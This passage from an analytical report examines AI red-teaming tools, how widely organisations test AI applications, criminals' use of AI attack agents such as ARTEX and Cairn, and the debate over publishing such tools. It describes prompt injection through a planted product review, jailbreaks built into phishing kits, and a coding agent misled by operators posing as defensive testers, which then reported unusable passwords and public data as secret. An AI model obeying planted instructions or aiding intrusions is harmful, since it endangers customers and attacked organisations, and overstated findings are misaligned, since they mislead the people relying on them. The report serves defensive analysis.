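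Smaller teams can at least put warnings where developers already look. Wadhams (2024), in *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing*, connected a static scanner to an organisation's issue tracker, where its developers kept their tasks. The scanner ran nightly or when someone proposed a code change, and a script then rewrote the results in a readable form and opened an issue for each one. The developers liked much of the process and said it made them more willing to use the scanner. This is evidence of willingness at one organisation, but it doesn't show how many flaws the developers fixed. If the nightly scans find many problems in old code, Facebook's experience suggests that many will go unfixed.

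The first scan of an existing program always produces such a list. OSS Scanner's first bundle of reports is one, although the maintainers who receive it have asked for it. The order of the list matters a great deal. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects, sends scan results privately to each project and lets it make repairs on its own schedule. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* explains that the reports start with the flaws a maintainer should handle soonest, given how people use the software. A flaw with a high severity rating goes further down if nobody can reach the code it is in. The shop's developer could order the results of the first scan the same way, then run the scanner on each new change.

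### Repairing an AI application

When a tool gets the shop's assistant to reveal another customer's order, the cause may be ordinary code that looks up any order number it receives. The developer can patch that code like any other software and confirm the repair with a simple test.

Many flaws in AI applications have no such patch. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a product review that makes the assistant tell customers to pay through a fake website. This can happen even if the shop's code has no errors, because the model receives both the review and the shop's instructions as text and can't reliably tell which to follow. The shop can filter the model's inputs and outputs, use a better-trained model, or limit what the assistant can see and do.

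A filter is the quickest fix to add. The shop could block every reply with a link to an outside website, but then customers wouldn't get links to the courier's tracking page. A looser filter would let those links through, along with some fake addresses. Anthropic faced the same trade-off with Fable, when its improved classifier stopped a jailbreak but flagged more harmless requests.

Retraining is usually up to the company that makes the model. The shop can report the problem and wait, or switch to another model. Retraining generally makes an attack less likely to succeed, but not impossible. If it cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.5%, an attacker needs 200 attempts on average instead of 20, which is still easy with a script. A new version of the model may also behave differently in other ways, so the shop has to rerun all its saved attacks and check that the assistant still does its ordinary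 job.

Reducing permissions is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour. The shop could stop the assistant from reading reviews, or from sending e-mail in any conversation where it has read text that outsiders can edit. But customers may have liked the assistant because it could summarise reviews and e-mail them the result. Whether to give that up is a business decision, and the developer who found the flaw may not have the authority to make it.

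It is also harder to tell when the repair is finished. The maintainer of a photo program can run the malformed image again and see whether the program still crashes. The shop's developer has to try many versions of the attack, several times each, and even if they all fail, the attack may still work occasionally. The team needs to decide beforehand what success rate it will accept. For an action such as sending out customers' addresses, it may accept no successful attacks, in which case the assistant shouldn't be able to take that action.

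## Which teams adopt the tools, and which gain most

Promptfoo's makers have published the most impressive adoption figures. When they announced the sale to OpenAI in March 2026, Webster and D'Angelo wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo, that 130,000 were active each month, and that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it.

The monthly figure suggests that many people use Promptfoo repeatedly, though it also includes anyone who tried it once that month. Promptfoo runs ordinary quality tests as well as attacks, so a developer who only checks whether a chatbot gives the right refund deadline counts as a user. A company with hundreds of AI applications counts towards the quarter if one team tests one of them.

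The usual measure of adoption for garak and PyRIT is the number of stars on GitHub, where their code is published. On 9 November 2026, Agent Security Index counted 26,998 stars for Promptfoo, 9,967 for garak and 4,777 for PyRIT. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, and people seldom remove it, so FuzzyAI still had 1,603 stars nine months after its last new code. PyRIT's lower number may only mean that there are fewer security teams than application developers, and one security team may protect a product with millions of users. Google's figure for OSS-Fuzz is more useful because it counts flaws that developers have fixed.

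### How many teams test their AI applications

Surveys in 2025 suggested that about a third of organisations tested their AI applications for security. According to ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws*, a survey by the testing company Applause found that 33% used red teaming when developing applications. The survey had more than 4,400 respondents, according to insideHPC's *Survey* (2025), but these included consumers, so fewer must have answered for an organisation. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports that, in a survey of more than 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU by the technology company SandboxAQ, only 28% of organisations had done a full security assessment specific to AI, although 79% already had AI in production.

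The World Economic Forum reports that the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools has since risen from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% did so only once, and about a third had no process for checking AI security before deployment. But an assessment could be as simple as sending the supplier a questionnaire, so the share of organisations that attack their own applications is probably well below 64%.

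Figures for single industries can be very unreliable. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports that only 6% of education organisations in a survey by the data-security company Kiteworks had red-teamed their AI. The survey had 225 respondents in ten industries, so if the industries were about equally represented, the 6% is one or two organisations.

Applause, SandboxAQ and Kiteworks all sell products or services that such organisations might buy, so they benefit if the gap looks large. Respondents may also not know how much of their organisation's AI has been tested. In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of security chiefs said they had limited insight into how their organisation used AI. These surveys are also unlikely to include a freelancer who runs garak on a laptop.

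### Red teamers on their own work

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, including company employees, outside contractors and university researchers. Most looked for harmful content rather than ways into a system, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

Ren and colleagues describe three ways in which organisations weaken red teaming, the first of which is resistance. Testing usually began after the product was built, when a serious finding meant expensive changes and a delayed release. One team broke into a weather-forecasting system and paused the sensors that fed its AI. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw. Managers at first thought the team's fake disaster reports might make good publicity, but then ordered the attacks to stop.

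Some teams aim only for the minimum. One tester received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to check whether a government chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company didn't want to be the worst in the industry on AI safety but was content to be second worst, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. Inertia is another problem. Testers who work closely with the developers learn how the model was trained and tend to attack it in the ways the developers expect.

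Red teamers also had little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A better tool would not have helped the weather team, which had already found the flaw. However, Ren and colleagues suggest that automated tools could help red teamers get their findings accepted.

Of the 15 interviewees in the main part of the study, 11 had high hopes for automation but did not use the available tools, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The apparent conflict with Promptfoo's figures may come from a difference in tasks. Whether text is harmful often depends on context, and automated evaluators are worst at such cases. It is easier to check whether one customer can see another's order.

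A tool's attacks reflect the limits of the people who write them. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of hostile prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. Nineteen worked only with single messages, not conversations, and none had red-teamed language models with anyone outside computer science.

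Ten of the 22 reused existing collections and usually accepted their definitions of harm. One who looked more closely removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Another found that most of the harmful requests in the BeaverTails collection were the same few requests reworded. A third concentrated on illegal advice because it seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. A developer who runs a ready-made test set relies on choices like these, usually without knowing about them.

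The 11 practitioners who tried the PersonaTeaming interface were more positive about automation than Ren's interviewees. One said it felt "less like adversarial work and more like collaborative brainstorming". Two saw it as a cheap substitute when an organisation has no human testers, but participants broadly agreed that it should not replace people. One pointed out that most of the tool's prompts about a social group sounded as if an outsider had written them.

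Deng and colleagues also found that participants who edited the suggested prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more imaginary attackers had fewer (−0.68). One participant edited nine times and succeeded four times. Another wrote the most imaginary attackers, edited three times and never succeeded. With only 11 participants, the exact numbers mean little, and more edits also mean more attempts. Still, participants who kept working on the tool's suggestions seem to have gained the most from it.

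### How a tool spreads between colleagues

For 23 years the X Window System, which draws the windows on many Unix computers, contained a flaw that could give an ordinary user full control of some machines. Developers found it in 2014 with cppcheck, a free static scanner that had been available since 2009. Other tools could have found it earlier, but apparently nobody had run them on that code.

In *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*, Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues use this case to ask why developers neglect tools that are free and effective. After interviewing 42 professional developers, they surveyed others at 14 companies and on five mailing lists for users of security tools. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The table shows how much the odds of using security tools rose with each extra point of agreement.

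| Statement | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| I have seen what others do using security tools | 4.46 |
| My superiors expect me to use security tools | 4.37 |
| Using security tools is, or would be, cost-effective | 3.95 |
| I know how to try out security tools satisfactorily | 3.18 |
| Colleagues who use security tools have more prestige | 3.16 |
| My organisation often holds training on security tools | 2.65 |
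| Security tools present their results understandably | 1.96 |
| I work on software for which security is very important | 1.49 |

Seeing a colleague use a scanner predicts adoption much better than working on software where security matters. The odds ratios are 4.46 and 1.49, comparing developers who agree with each statement to those who are neutral. If a third of neutral developers use security tools, about 69% of those who agree with the first statement would use them, compared with about 43% of those who agree with the second.

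The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. In the first round, 130 of 194 respondents never used security tools, so the researchers turned to the mailing lists to find more users. Members of a mailing list about a security tool are likely to have seen what others do with it. People who already use a tool also have more chances to notice colleagues doing the same. The survey, published in 2015, also predates all the tools for AI applications.

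Every interviewee whose employer required security tools used them. In the survey, developers trusted recommendations from other developers and from managers more than those from websites, and trusted advertisements least. The high trust in managers surprised the researchers, who suspected it was partly because managers had chosen many of the respondents.

If tools spread through colleagues and superiors, small companies have a disadvantage that a free licence doesn't remove. A company's only developer has no colleague to copy and no superior who knows enough to expect a scan. In a large company, one enthusiast can show a whole department how to use garak in an afternoon. Witschey and colleagues recommend that security specialists run their checks alongside developers instead of sending them reports.

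### Do novices or experts gain more?

A tool can supply attacks that a novice doesn't know, but it can't fully replace the knowledge needed to check the results. So the tools may help novices more with finding possible flaws and experts more with working out which ones are real.

The test on a university network fits this pattern. The AI agent ARTEMIS came close to the best professional and finished far ahead of the weakest. A client would have done much better with the agent than with the weakest tester, but slightly worse than with the best. Some of the agent's findings were wrong, though, and a novice would have had more trouble spotting them. The test also compared people against agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much an agent helps a person.

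Experts have trouble with AI advice too. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 61% of security practitioners used AI in red-team work in 2026, up from 33% a year earlier. Only 27% described their AI systems as fully established, and most were still trying them out or using them in a supporting role. *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, in Journal of Accountancy, reports that about two-thirds of respondents to a SANS survey said AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year. These respondents could tell that the advice was wrong, but a novice who followed it might never find out.

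Finding out whether novices or experts gain more from a tool would take an experiment that gives both groups the same targets, with and without the tool, and counts the real flaws each group finds. The PersonaTeaming study can't show this because all its participants were practitioners, and all of them did the manual exercise first, so they had already had practice when they used the new interface. Deng and colleagues want to test the interface next on ordinary users who know little about AI.

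### What each group gains, and what it needs

Which teams gain most also depends on whether we count flaws per application or in total. In an invented example, each application has ten common flaws and a tool finds six of them. A large company's testers already find eight by hand, so if the tool is equally likely to find any of the ten, it finds 1.2 more on average (0.6 × 2). For a shop with no testers, it finds six more. But if the large company has 200 applications and only enough testers for 20, the tool finds 24 more flaws in those 20 and 1,080 more in the other 180.

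Large companies therefore gain most from coverage, if they have people to deal with the results. Money alone doesn't seem to guarantee that. Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) covers only organisations with at least 3,000 employees, yet half the respondents named a lack of in-house expertise as a top barrier to securing AI. Three-quarters of the security chiefs said they were using their existing security controls to protect AI systems. Large companies do find it easier to qualify for the restricted models. One engineer interviewed by Ren also thought, plausibly, that market leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu could afford more staff and computing power for security, while companies trying to catch up only wanted to avoid mistakes.

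The shop has one advantage over a large company: its developer can find a flaw in the morning and fix it in the afternoon without having to persuade a product director or a separate team of engineers. The shop needs a day or two to set up the tool, an accurate description of the application, and someone to read the replies. However, the developer tends to look for flaws where they expect them, much as Ren's interviewees did when they worked too closely with the people who had trained the model.

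Maintainers of open-source projects can gain without adopting a tool, since other people scan their code and report the flaws. But they have to spend time checking those reports, and most need help fixing the flaws. Maintainers who run a scanner themselves can choose when the reports arrive.

Independent testers and their clients can now cover in a few hours what used to take days. Testers who mainly run standard scans will find it harder to charge for them when clients can download the same program. Choosing what to attack, checking the results and explaining what matters remain valuable. Freelancers face an extra obstacle because OpenAI and Anthropic don't give individuals the level of access meant for penetration testing.

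Outside testers don't always have much independence either. Both of Ren's interviewees from outside red-teaming firms described pressure to let the defenders win, and one was told to stop once the attacks succeeded. A contract could help by setting the length of the test, naming who receives the report and preventing the client from ending the test merely because the defenders are doing badly, but the tester would still depend on the client for future work.

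Companies that sell red-teaming tools can gain whether or not anyone fixes the flaws the tools find. Promptfoo was about two years old and had 23 employees when OpenAI agreed to buy it. A seller needs real findings to keep its customers, but a demonstration with many findings helps win them in the first place. Sellers therefore have little commercial reason to tighten an evaluator that reports flaws too readily until customers start checking the results.

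End users are the largest group. They can benefit without installing anything or reading a report, but only when a developer fixes a problem, and they usually can't tell whether anyone has tested the product. How much they benefit depends largely on whether the testers had them in mind. Ren and colleagues asked their interviewees whom they were trying to protect and got vague and varied answers, such as teenagers, people who are easily misled, or only paying customers.

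Some organisations did ask users. One team learned from its own survey that older people were unlikely to trust an AI warning system again after it had given them false information. Another, testing an AI therapist, arranged for a human counsellor to follow up with users who showed signs of distress. Neither team could have learned what its users needed from a standard set of attacks.

### Testing for show

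Many organisations test because a regulator, customer or auditor expects it. Agent Security Index advises buyers to check whether a tool's results fit a classification their auditors know, such as the OWASP lists. This is sensible, since a report that nobody outside the team understands may not persuade anyone to pay for repairs, although a team can also pass the audit without changing anything.

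Feffer and colleagues warn that presenting red teaming as the answer to every AI risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. In the six exercises they studied, every team found harmful or risky behaviour, but no company decided against releasing its model. Companies often gave no details of how they had reduced the risks, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had. Feffer and colleagues also read the public comments sent to NIST about AI red teaming and concluded that public discussion of it does more to calm regulators than to offer a concrete solution.

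All six models came out, but that alone is weak evidence of theatre. A company that finds and fixes a problem has good reason to release the model, and one that cancelled a model might never publish the test. The online shopping engineer's remark about being second worst is more direct evidence, because it describes an intention to do just enough.

Even so, a test done for the wrong reasons can find real flaws. Feffer and colleagues report that in all six cases red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The penetration-testing company Cobalt rated 32% of its findings in AI systems as high risk, compared with 12% of all its findings, according to TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026). Cobalt sells these tests and its clients chose to buy them, so the percentages may not apply to AI systems in general.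 They still suggest that even a routine test of an AI application is likely to find something worth fixing.

Teams can also repeat basic tests often, and Agent Security Index recommends running them on every release instead of once a year. Suppose an expert tests the shop's assistant once a year and never misses a flaw. A flaw that appears at a random time will go undetected for six months on average. A weekly scan with only a one-in-five chance of triggering the same flaw each time will find it after about a month on average. The scan is therefore better for common flaws, but it will never find a flaw it has no attack for, so the expert is better for flaws particular to the shop.

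Whether a regular scan is more than a show depends largely on what the shop does when the assistant fails it. The questions Feffer and colleagues propose for red-teaming exercises include what level of risk is acceptable, who is responsible for repairs, and how anyone will check that the repairs worked. The shop could settle these in advance by deciding that the assistant goes offline if a scan obtains another customer's address, and stays offline until the developer has repeated the attack against the repaired version. An auditor could then ask for the dates of past failures and repairs, which would be harder to produce for show than a single clean report.

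## What attackers gain from the same tools

Criminals can download the free tools as easily as the shop's developer can, and they use them without the owner's permission. How much they gain depends on the tool. A library of prompts for testing chatbots offers little to someone who wants to steal a customer database, but an AI agent that finds a way into a server and searches it does much of the work of stealing it.

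### Time, skill and cover

A packaged tool saves an attacker from building one. Hilt and Zahravi, in *From Defense to Offense*, describe criminals who run open-source red-teaming tools as published, and others who use the code as a template and add their own. The time saved matters most just after a flaw becomes public, when many system owners have not yet installed the fix.

These tools also replace some skill. An attacker who can't write an exploit can run one from Metasploit, as critics complained in 2004. But a tool covers only the cases its makers anticipated, so an unskilled user can get stuck when a target is unusual.

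Popular tools also help attackers hide, because testers, students and administrators run the same programs and leave similar traces. AWS warned in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) that finding one of these tools does not by itself prove a break-in. How well this hides attackers depends on who is looking. A shop's developer knows whether the shop has ordered a test that week, so an unexpected trace of Metasploit is a serious warning. A large company that runs tests all year first has to check whether the trace came from one of them. A company that rents out servers usually can't tell whether a customer scanning somebody else's machine has permission.

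When attackers use a public tool, defenders can install it themselves and learn what traces to look for, which they can't do with a program that a criminal wrote in private. After AWS published the address of a server used in attacks, the security company Team Cymru found that the server identified itself as CyberStrikeAI, an open-source testing platform from China, and searched for others that did the same. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports 21 addresses running the platform between 20 January and 26 February 2026. The search showed where the tool was running, but not who was using it or whether they had permission.

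Attackers can remove such traces by changing the tool, and AI makes this easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Known traces therefore help mainly against careless attackers, who seem to be common. The attacker that AWS investigated, for example, had left attack plans and stolen passwords unencrypted on a publicly readable server.

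### Cobalt Strike and Metasploit

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program from 2012 that imitates an intruder. Testers use it to plant a small program on a machine, control the machine remotely and see whether the defenders notice. Criminals use pirated copies, mostly of older versions. Microsoft reports that attackers used a pirated copy against Ireland's health service in 2021. They took over more than 80% of its computer systems and forced the service, an organisation of over 100,000 people, offline. Within two years, hackers had used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices. Britain's National Crime Agency also links pirated copies to investigations of Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti, three criminal malware operations.

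In March 2023 a US federal court allowed Microsoft, Health-ISAC (the health sector's security network) and Fortra (which had bought Cobalt Strike in 2020) to disrupt the servers behind illegal copies of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* presents this as a new approach, because the company had previously targeted particular families of malware, not illegal copies of a legitimate product.

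Police then ran Operation Morpheus. According to Europol, they reported 690 addresses to Internet companies in 27 countries between 24 and 28 June 2024, and 593 of those addresses (86%) were offline by the end of the week.

Two years into the campaign, Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, said the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80%. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* adds that the partners had seized more than 200 domains. On average, they took servers down within two weeks of detecting them, or within one week in the United States. These are Fortra's own figures, and they don't show whether attacks fell, because criminals who lost Cobalt Strike could have moved to another tool.

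Criminals could have moved to Metasploit. Its core is free, so its maker has no pirated copies to hunt down. The attacker that AWS investigated planned to use Meterpreter, the Metasploit payload that gives remote control of a machine, to extract the password databases of company networks. AWS confirmed that the attacker obtained complete databases from some victims.

### Attacks with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

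In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a set of mostly open-source testing tools. They told the model they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

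Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It estimated the AI's share of the work from the pace and volume of requests, and it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without publishing the evidence. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so its operators had to check its results, as legitimate testers do.

The evidence for another early case is weaker. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Weaponize HexStrike AI* (2025) relays a report by the security company Check Point that users of criminal forums claimed to have exploited three recently disclosed Citrix flaws with HexStrike AI, a new AI-driven testing tool. Some of them were also offering lists of machines that looked vulnerable, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

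The AWS case is much better documented because investigators had the attacker's own files. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. They got in through login pages that were open to the Internet and protected only by weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls' software. The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts and plan attacks, but largely failed at anything beyond the easiest route. Their notes record patched services and closed ports, and they then moved on to softer targets.

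Team Cymru saw traffic between the CyberStrikeAI server and FortiGate devices, which is good evidence that the platform played some part. Team Cymru also suggested that Chinese state hackers were likely to adopt the tool, basing this forecast on the developer's links to organisations with reported ties to Chinese intelligence, not on an observed attack. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered further attacks using the platform, which the security company TrendAI had analysed.

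In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The month-long campaign used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, who paid for the computing and whose names were on the account records. Anthropic says that this activist and at least one criminal group used public attack-agent frameworks such as PentAGI.

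Cairn, another open-source framework, needs even less from its user. The security company Palo Alto Networks traced 25 operations run with Cairn in August and September 2026, aimed at at least 19 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), the attackers gained access or extracted data at ten of them, often after typing little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. At a US teachers' union they reached more than a million member records. The investigators could see which models the attackers had used and how long each operation took, but they had to infer that one person or a small team was responsible. They had only moderate confidence that the purpose was intelligence collection linked to China. Somebody had gathered access details for at least one target beforehand, so the attacks were not fully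 automated.

ARTEX, which appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, may be the most widely used tool of this kind. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that various attackers had been using it since at least August, and that South Korean financial institutions lost the personal data of about 67,000 people. Attackers also used it to target the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 customers of the software provider ConnectWise, according to *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (International Business Times Australia, 2026). The fastest intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

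Counts of ARTEX installations don't show how many criminals use it. The FBI cited more than 1,600 control pages open to the Internet in November. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that the research company Censys had found 1,465, and that about 10% of those machines also ran another tool common in attacks. The rest could belong to criminals, testers or curious people.

The tool's popularity also makes it harder to identify attackers. The security company CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker in the Korean bank cases was probably a Chinese speaker, because ARTEX is Chinese-made and the prompts were in Chinese. The prompts are much stronger evidence, since anyone can download ARTEX.

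### Probe libraries and attack agents

The tools in all these cases attack ordinary software and networks. A criminal would get much less from garak or a similar library, whose attacks are public and gradually stop working. Even a successful jailbreak usually produces forbidden text rather than access to a computer.

Criminals want jailbreaks that still work, because they need models to help them. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that some phishing kits now contain a language model with a jailbreak built in. So a collection of fresh attacks, like the one Mozilla sells, would be worth more to criminals than the scanner that sends the attacks.

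The difference between the two families shrinks when an AI application holds something valuable. One Russian-speaking criminal group planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which leaked its access keys for several AI providers. The group tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. Promptfoo and PyRIT test for this kind of attack, called prompt injection. If the shop's assistant could issue refunds or log in to the payment system, a tool good at manipulating it would become useful to a thief.

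### What a tool adds to what attackers already had

Almost any tool can help a criminal, so the harm from publishing one depends on what it lets attackers do that they could not do before. Suppose a thief works 40 hours a week and needs 20 hours to break into a company by hand, which allows two attacks a week. With a coding agent and separate free tools, each attack takes five hours, so the thief can make eight. A new all-in-one framework cuts the time to two hours, which allows twenty. The framework adds twelve attacks a week, not eighteen, because the thief could already make eight without it. If a free rival framework already cuts the time to two and a half hours, the new one adds only four.

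These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 built its own framework before either CyberStrikeAI or ARTEX was public, so a well-funded team probably gains little from a packaged one. The cases suggest that the gain is larger for people working alone, such as the French activist, or for users who can't repair a failed attack.

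Good coding agents reduce the gain for attackers too. Check Point Research describes a developer who used AI to write VoidLink, an 88,000-line attack framework, in under a week. Withholding a similar framework might delay a competent programmer by a few days. It would probably delay someone like the FortiGate attacker longer, because they could get a model to write code but couldn't fix it when it failed.

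Anthropic's records of banned accounts give some idea of what attackers use AI models for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company closed for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

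The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). This small gap fits the idea that AI makes up for missing skill, but Anthropic has no figures for what the same people could do without AI.

An attack framework also needs a model that won't refuse its requests. Cairn's operators used models from the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek, and neither refused. DeepSeek models were also the most common in the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. But in July 2026 Check Point Research reported that most attackers preferred jailbroken mainstream models to running their own. Attackers may have changed their habits since then, or the reports may cover different groups. Either way, the Cairn case supports Cisco Talos's argument against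 gated access, which is that attackers can use open models instead. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, but it may not have detected every case.

So far, the agents have increased the volume of attacks more than their novelty. Palo Alto Networks found that the Cairn attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and old unpatched flaws, and Anthropic found that none of its cases depended on a wholly new technique. There are signs that this is changing, as one Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws and collected more than a dozen possible ones in a single month. Those flaws may have been new, although the group would have exploited them in familiar ways.

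The extra volume of attacks matters for the shop because breaking into a small website may not have been worth an afternoon of a skilled thief's time, but it may be worth typing one line. Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to make such targets profitable. The shop's best protection is still using strong passwords, requiring a second login step for staff and installing updates promptly.

### The dispute over publishing

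People who want to restrict publication argue that each new framework makes complicated attacks easier. *Open source AI is accelerating the weaponization cycle*, from the security company Hadrian, argues that free release spreads such tools far beyond their developers, so attackers pick up research methods faster. Some developers have come to a similar view. ARTEX's author removed the code on 8 October 2026 because of misuse. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the company ThreatBook has also withdrawn its tool.

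Withdrawing the two tools did not work well, because independent copies of both remain available. Attackers have used AntiFox, built from an early version of ARTEX, to search companies' cloud accounts. A developer worried about misuse therefore has to decide whether to publish a tool before its first release.

People who publish these tools reply that defenders need the same abilities. Anthropic made this case for its models in 2025, and pointed out that its investigators had used Claude to analyse the data from the campaign that had misused it. The company sells the model, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Publishers can also point to Cobalt Strike, which criminals used even though it was never free. Restricting it may even have hurt defenders. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) quotes a complaint that the maker's policy left security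 companies unable to defend against cracked copies.

Fortra could take action against unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike because they were illegal, and the number in use fell. Nobody can take the same action against copies of a program whose licence lets everyone copy it.

The publishers' reply is convincing for tools that find and confirm flaws, and for exploit kits that have been free for twenty years, because one more copy adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do. It is less convincing for a new agent that can run an entire break-in from a one-line instruction. Such an agent most helps people who could not have built it, and its most likely victims are system owners who don't follow security news.

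Developers could also publish only part of such an agent. ARTEX automated every stage of an attack, including copying out the victim's data. A tester needs to find the flaw and show that it is real, but seldom needs software that copies out the whole database. An attacker could add the missing stages to a public copy, but would need the time and skill that the complete package saves.

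## Whether wider access makes software and AI systems safer overall

Attackers and defenders use the same red-teaming tools, so the overall effect depends on which side gains more. Sinha and colleagues accept that criminals misuse open-source tools such as Metasploit, but argue that mature tools "consistently promote a defender's advantage" because organisations can find and repair flaws before a system goes into use. They support this with a literature review, but do not compare attacks before and after a tool's release.

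An older, opposing argument is that the same tool might help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw while a defender has to repair them all. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004) went further and asked whether looking for flaws was worth the effort at all.

### A race for each flaw

A small model helps to show what the answer depends on. Take one flaw in a program that people already use. Attackers find it at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*. Once defenders have found it, the repair takes *R* years. Attackers lose the race only if defenders find the flaw first, which has probability *d*/(*a* + *d*), and the attackers then fail to find it during the repair, which has probability *e*^(−*aR*). So

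chance that attackers find the flaw before its repair = 1 − *d*/(*a* + *d*) × *e*^(−*aR*)

All the numbers in the table are invented. In the first row, defenders find the flaw before attackers do three times out of four (0.3/0.4). When they do, attackers fail to find it during the three-month repair 97.5% of the time. The probability that attackers find the flaw before it is fixed is therefore 1 − 0.75 × 0.975, or about 27%.

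| Case | *a* | *d* | *R* | Chance that attackers find it before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 42% |
| Both search ten times faster, and repair is ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 0.025 | 27% |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 0.1 | 3 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Only attackers search ten times faster | 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 82% |

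A free tool that speeds up both sides equally makes things worse unless repairs speed up too. Defenders still find a flaw first three times out of four, but attackers have time to find many more flaws during a three-month repair. A tool that only defenders have helps a great deal, even if the extra reports slow down maintainers. In the fourth row, if attackers remain slow, defenders are better off than at the starting point until repairs take about 2.8 years.

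Sinha and colleagues' argument is strongest for unreleased software, because attackers can't search it. At the faster rate of three a year, a developer who runs a tool for three months before release will find about 53% of the flaws (1 − *e*^(−0.75)).

The formula treats the two searches as independent, although people who use the same tool tend to find the same flaws. It leaves out what happens after the repair, although a patch can show attackers where the flaw was, and some users never install it. It also counts a flaw as lost once attackers find it, although they may never exploit it and defenders may still find it later.

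### How often two parties find the same flaw

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, got access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Zero-day exploits use flaws that have no public fix. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found that outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of these flaws in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. On average, an exploit and its flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years.

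Columbia University's Jason Healey objected that RAND compared the collection only with publicly disclosed flaws, so it could not tell how often two secret owners, such as rival intelligence agencies, hold the same flaw (The Intercept, 2017). That overlap matters to a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. But public disclosures are the right comparison for the race between public tools and attackers, because they show how often defenders find flaws that a skilled private group already has.

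A rate of 5.76% a year corresponds to a *d* of about 0.06 in the model, a fifth of the invented 0.3. If AI tools made public searchers ten times faster, they would find about 45% of such flaws within a year, assuming a constant rate. Attackers who can now rely on a secret flaw for years would lose it much sooner. The model leaves out this benefit because it counts those flaws as already lost.

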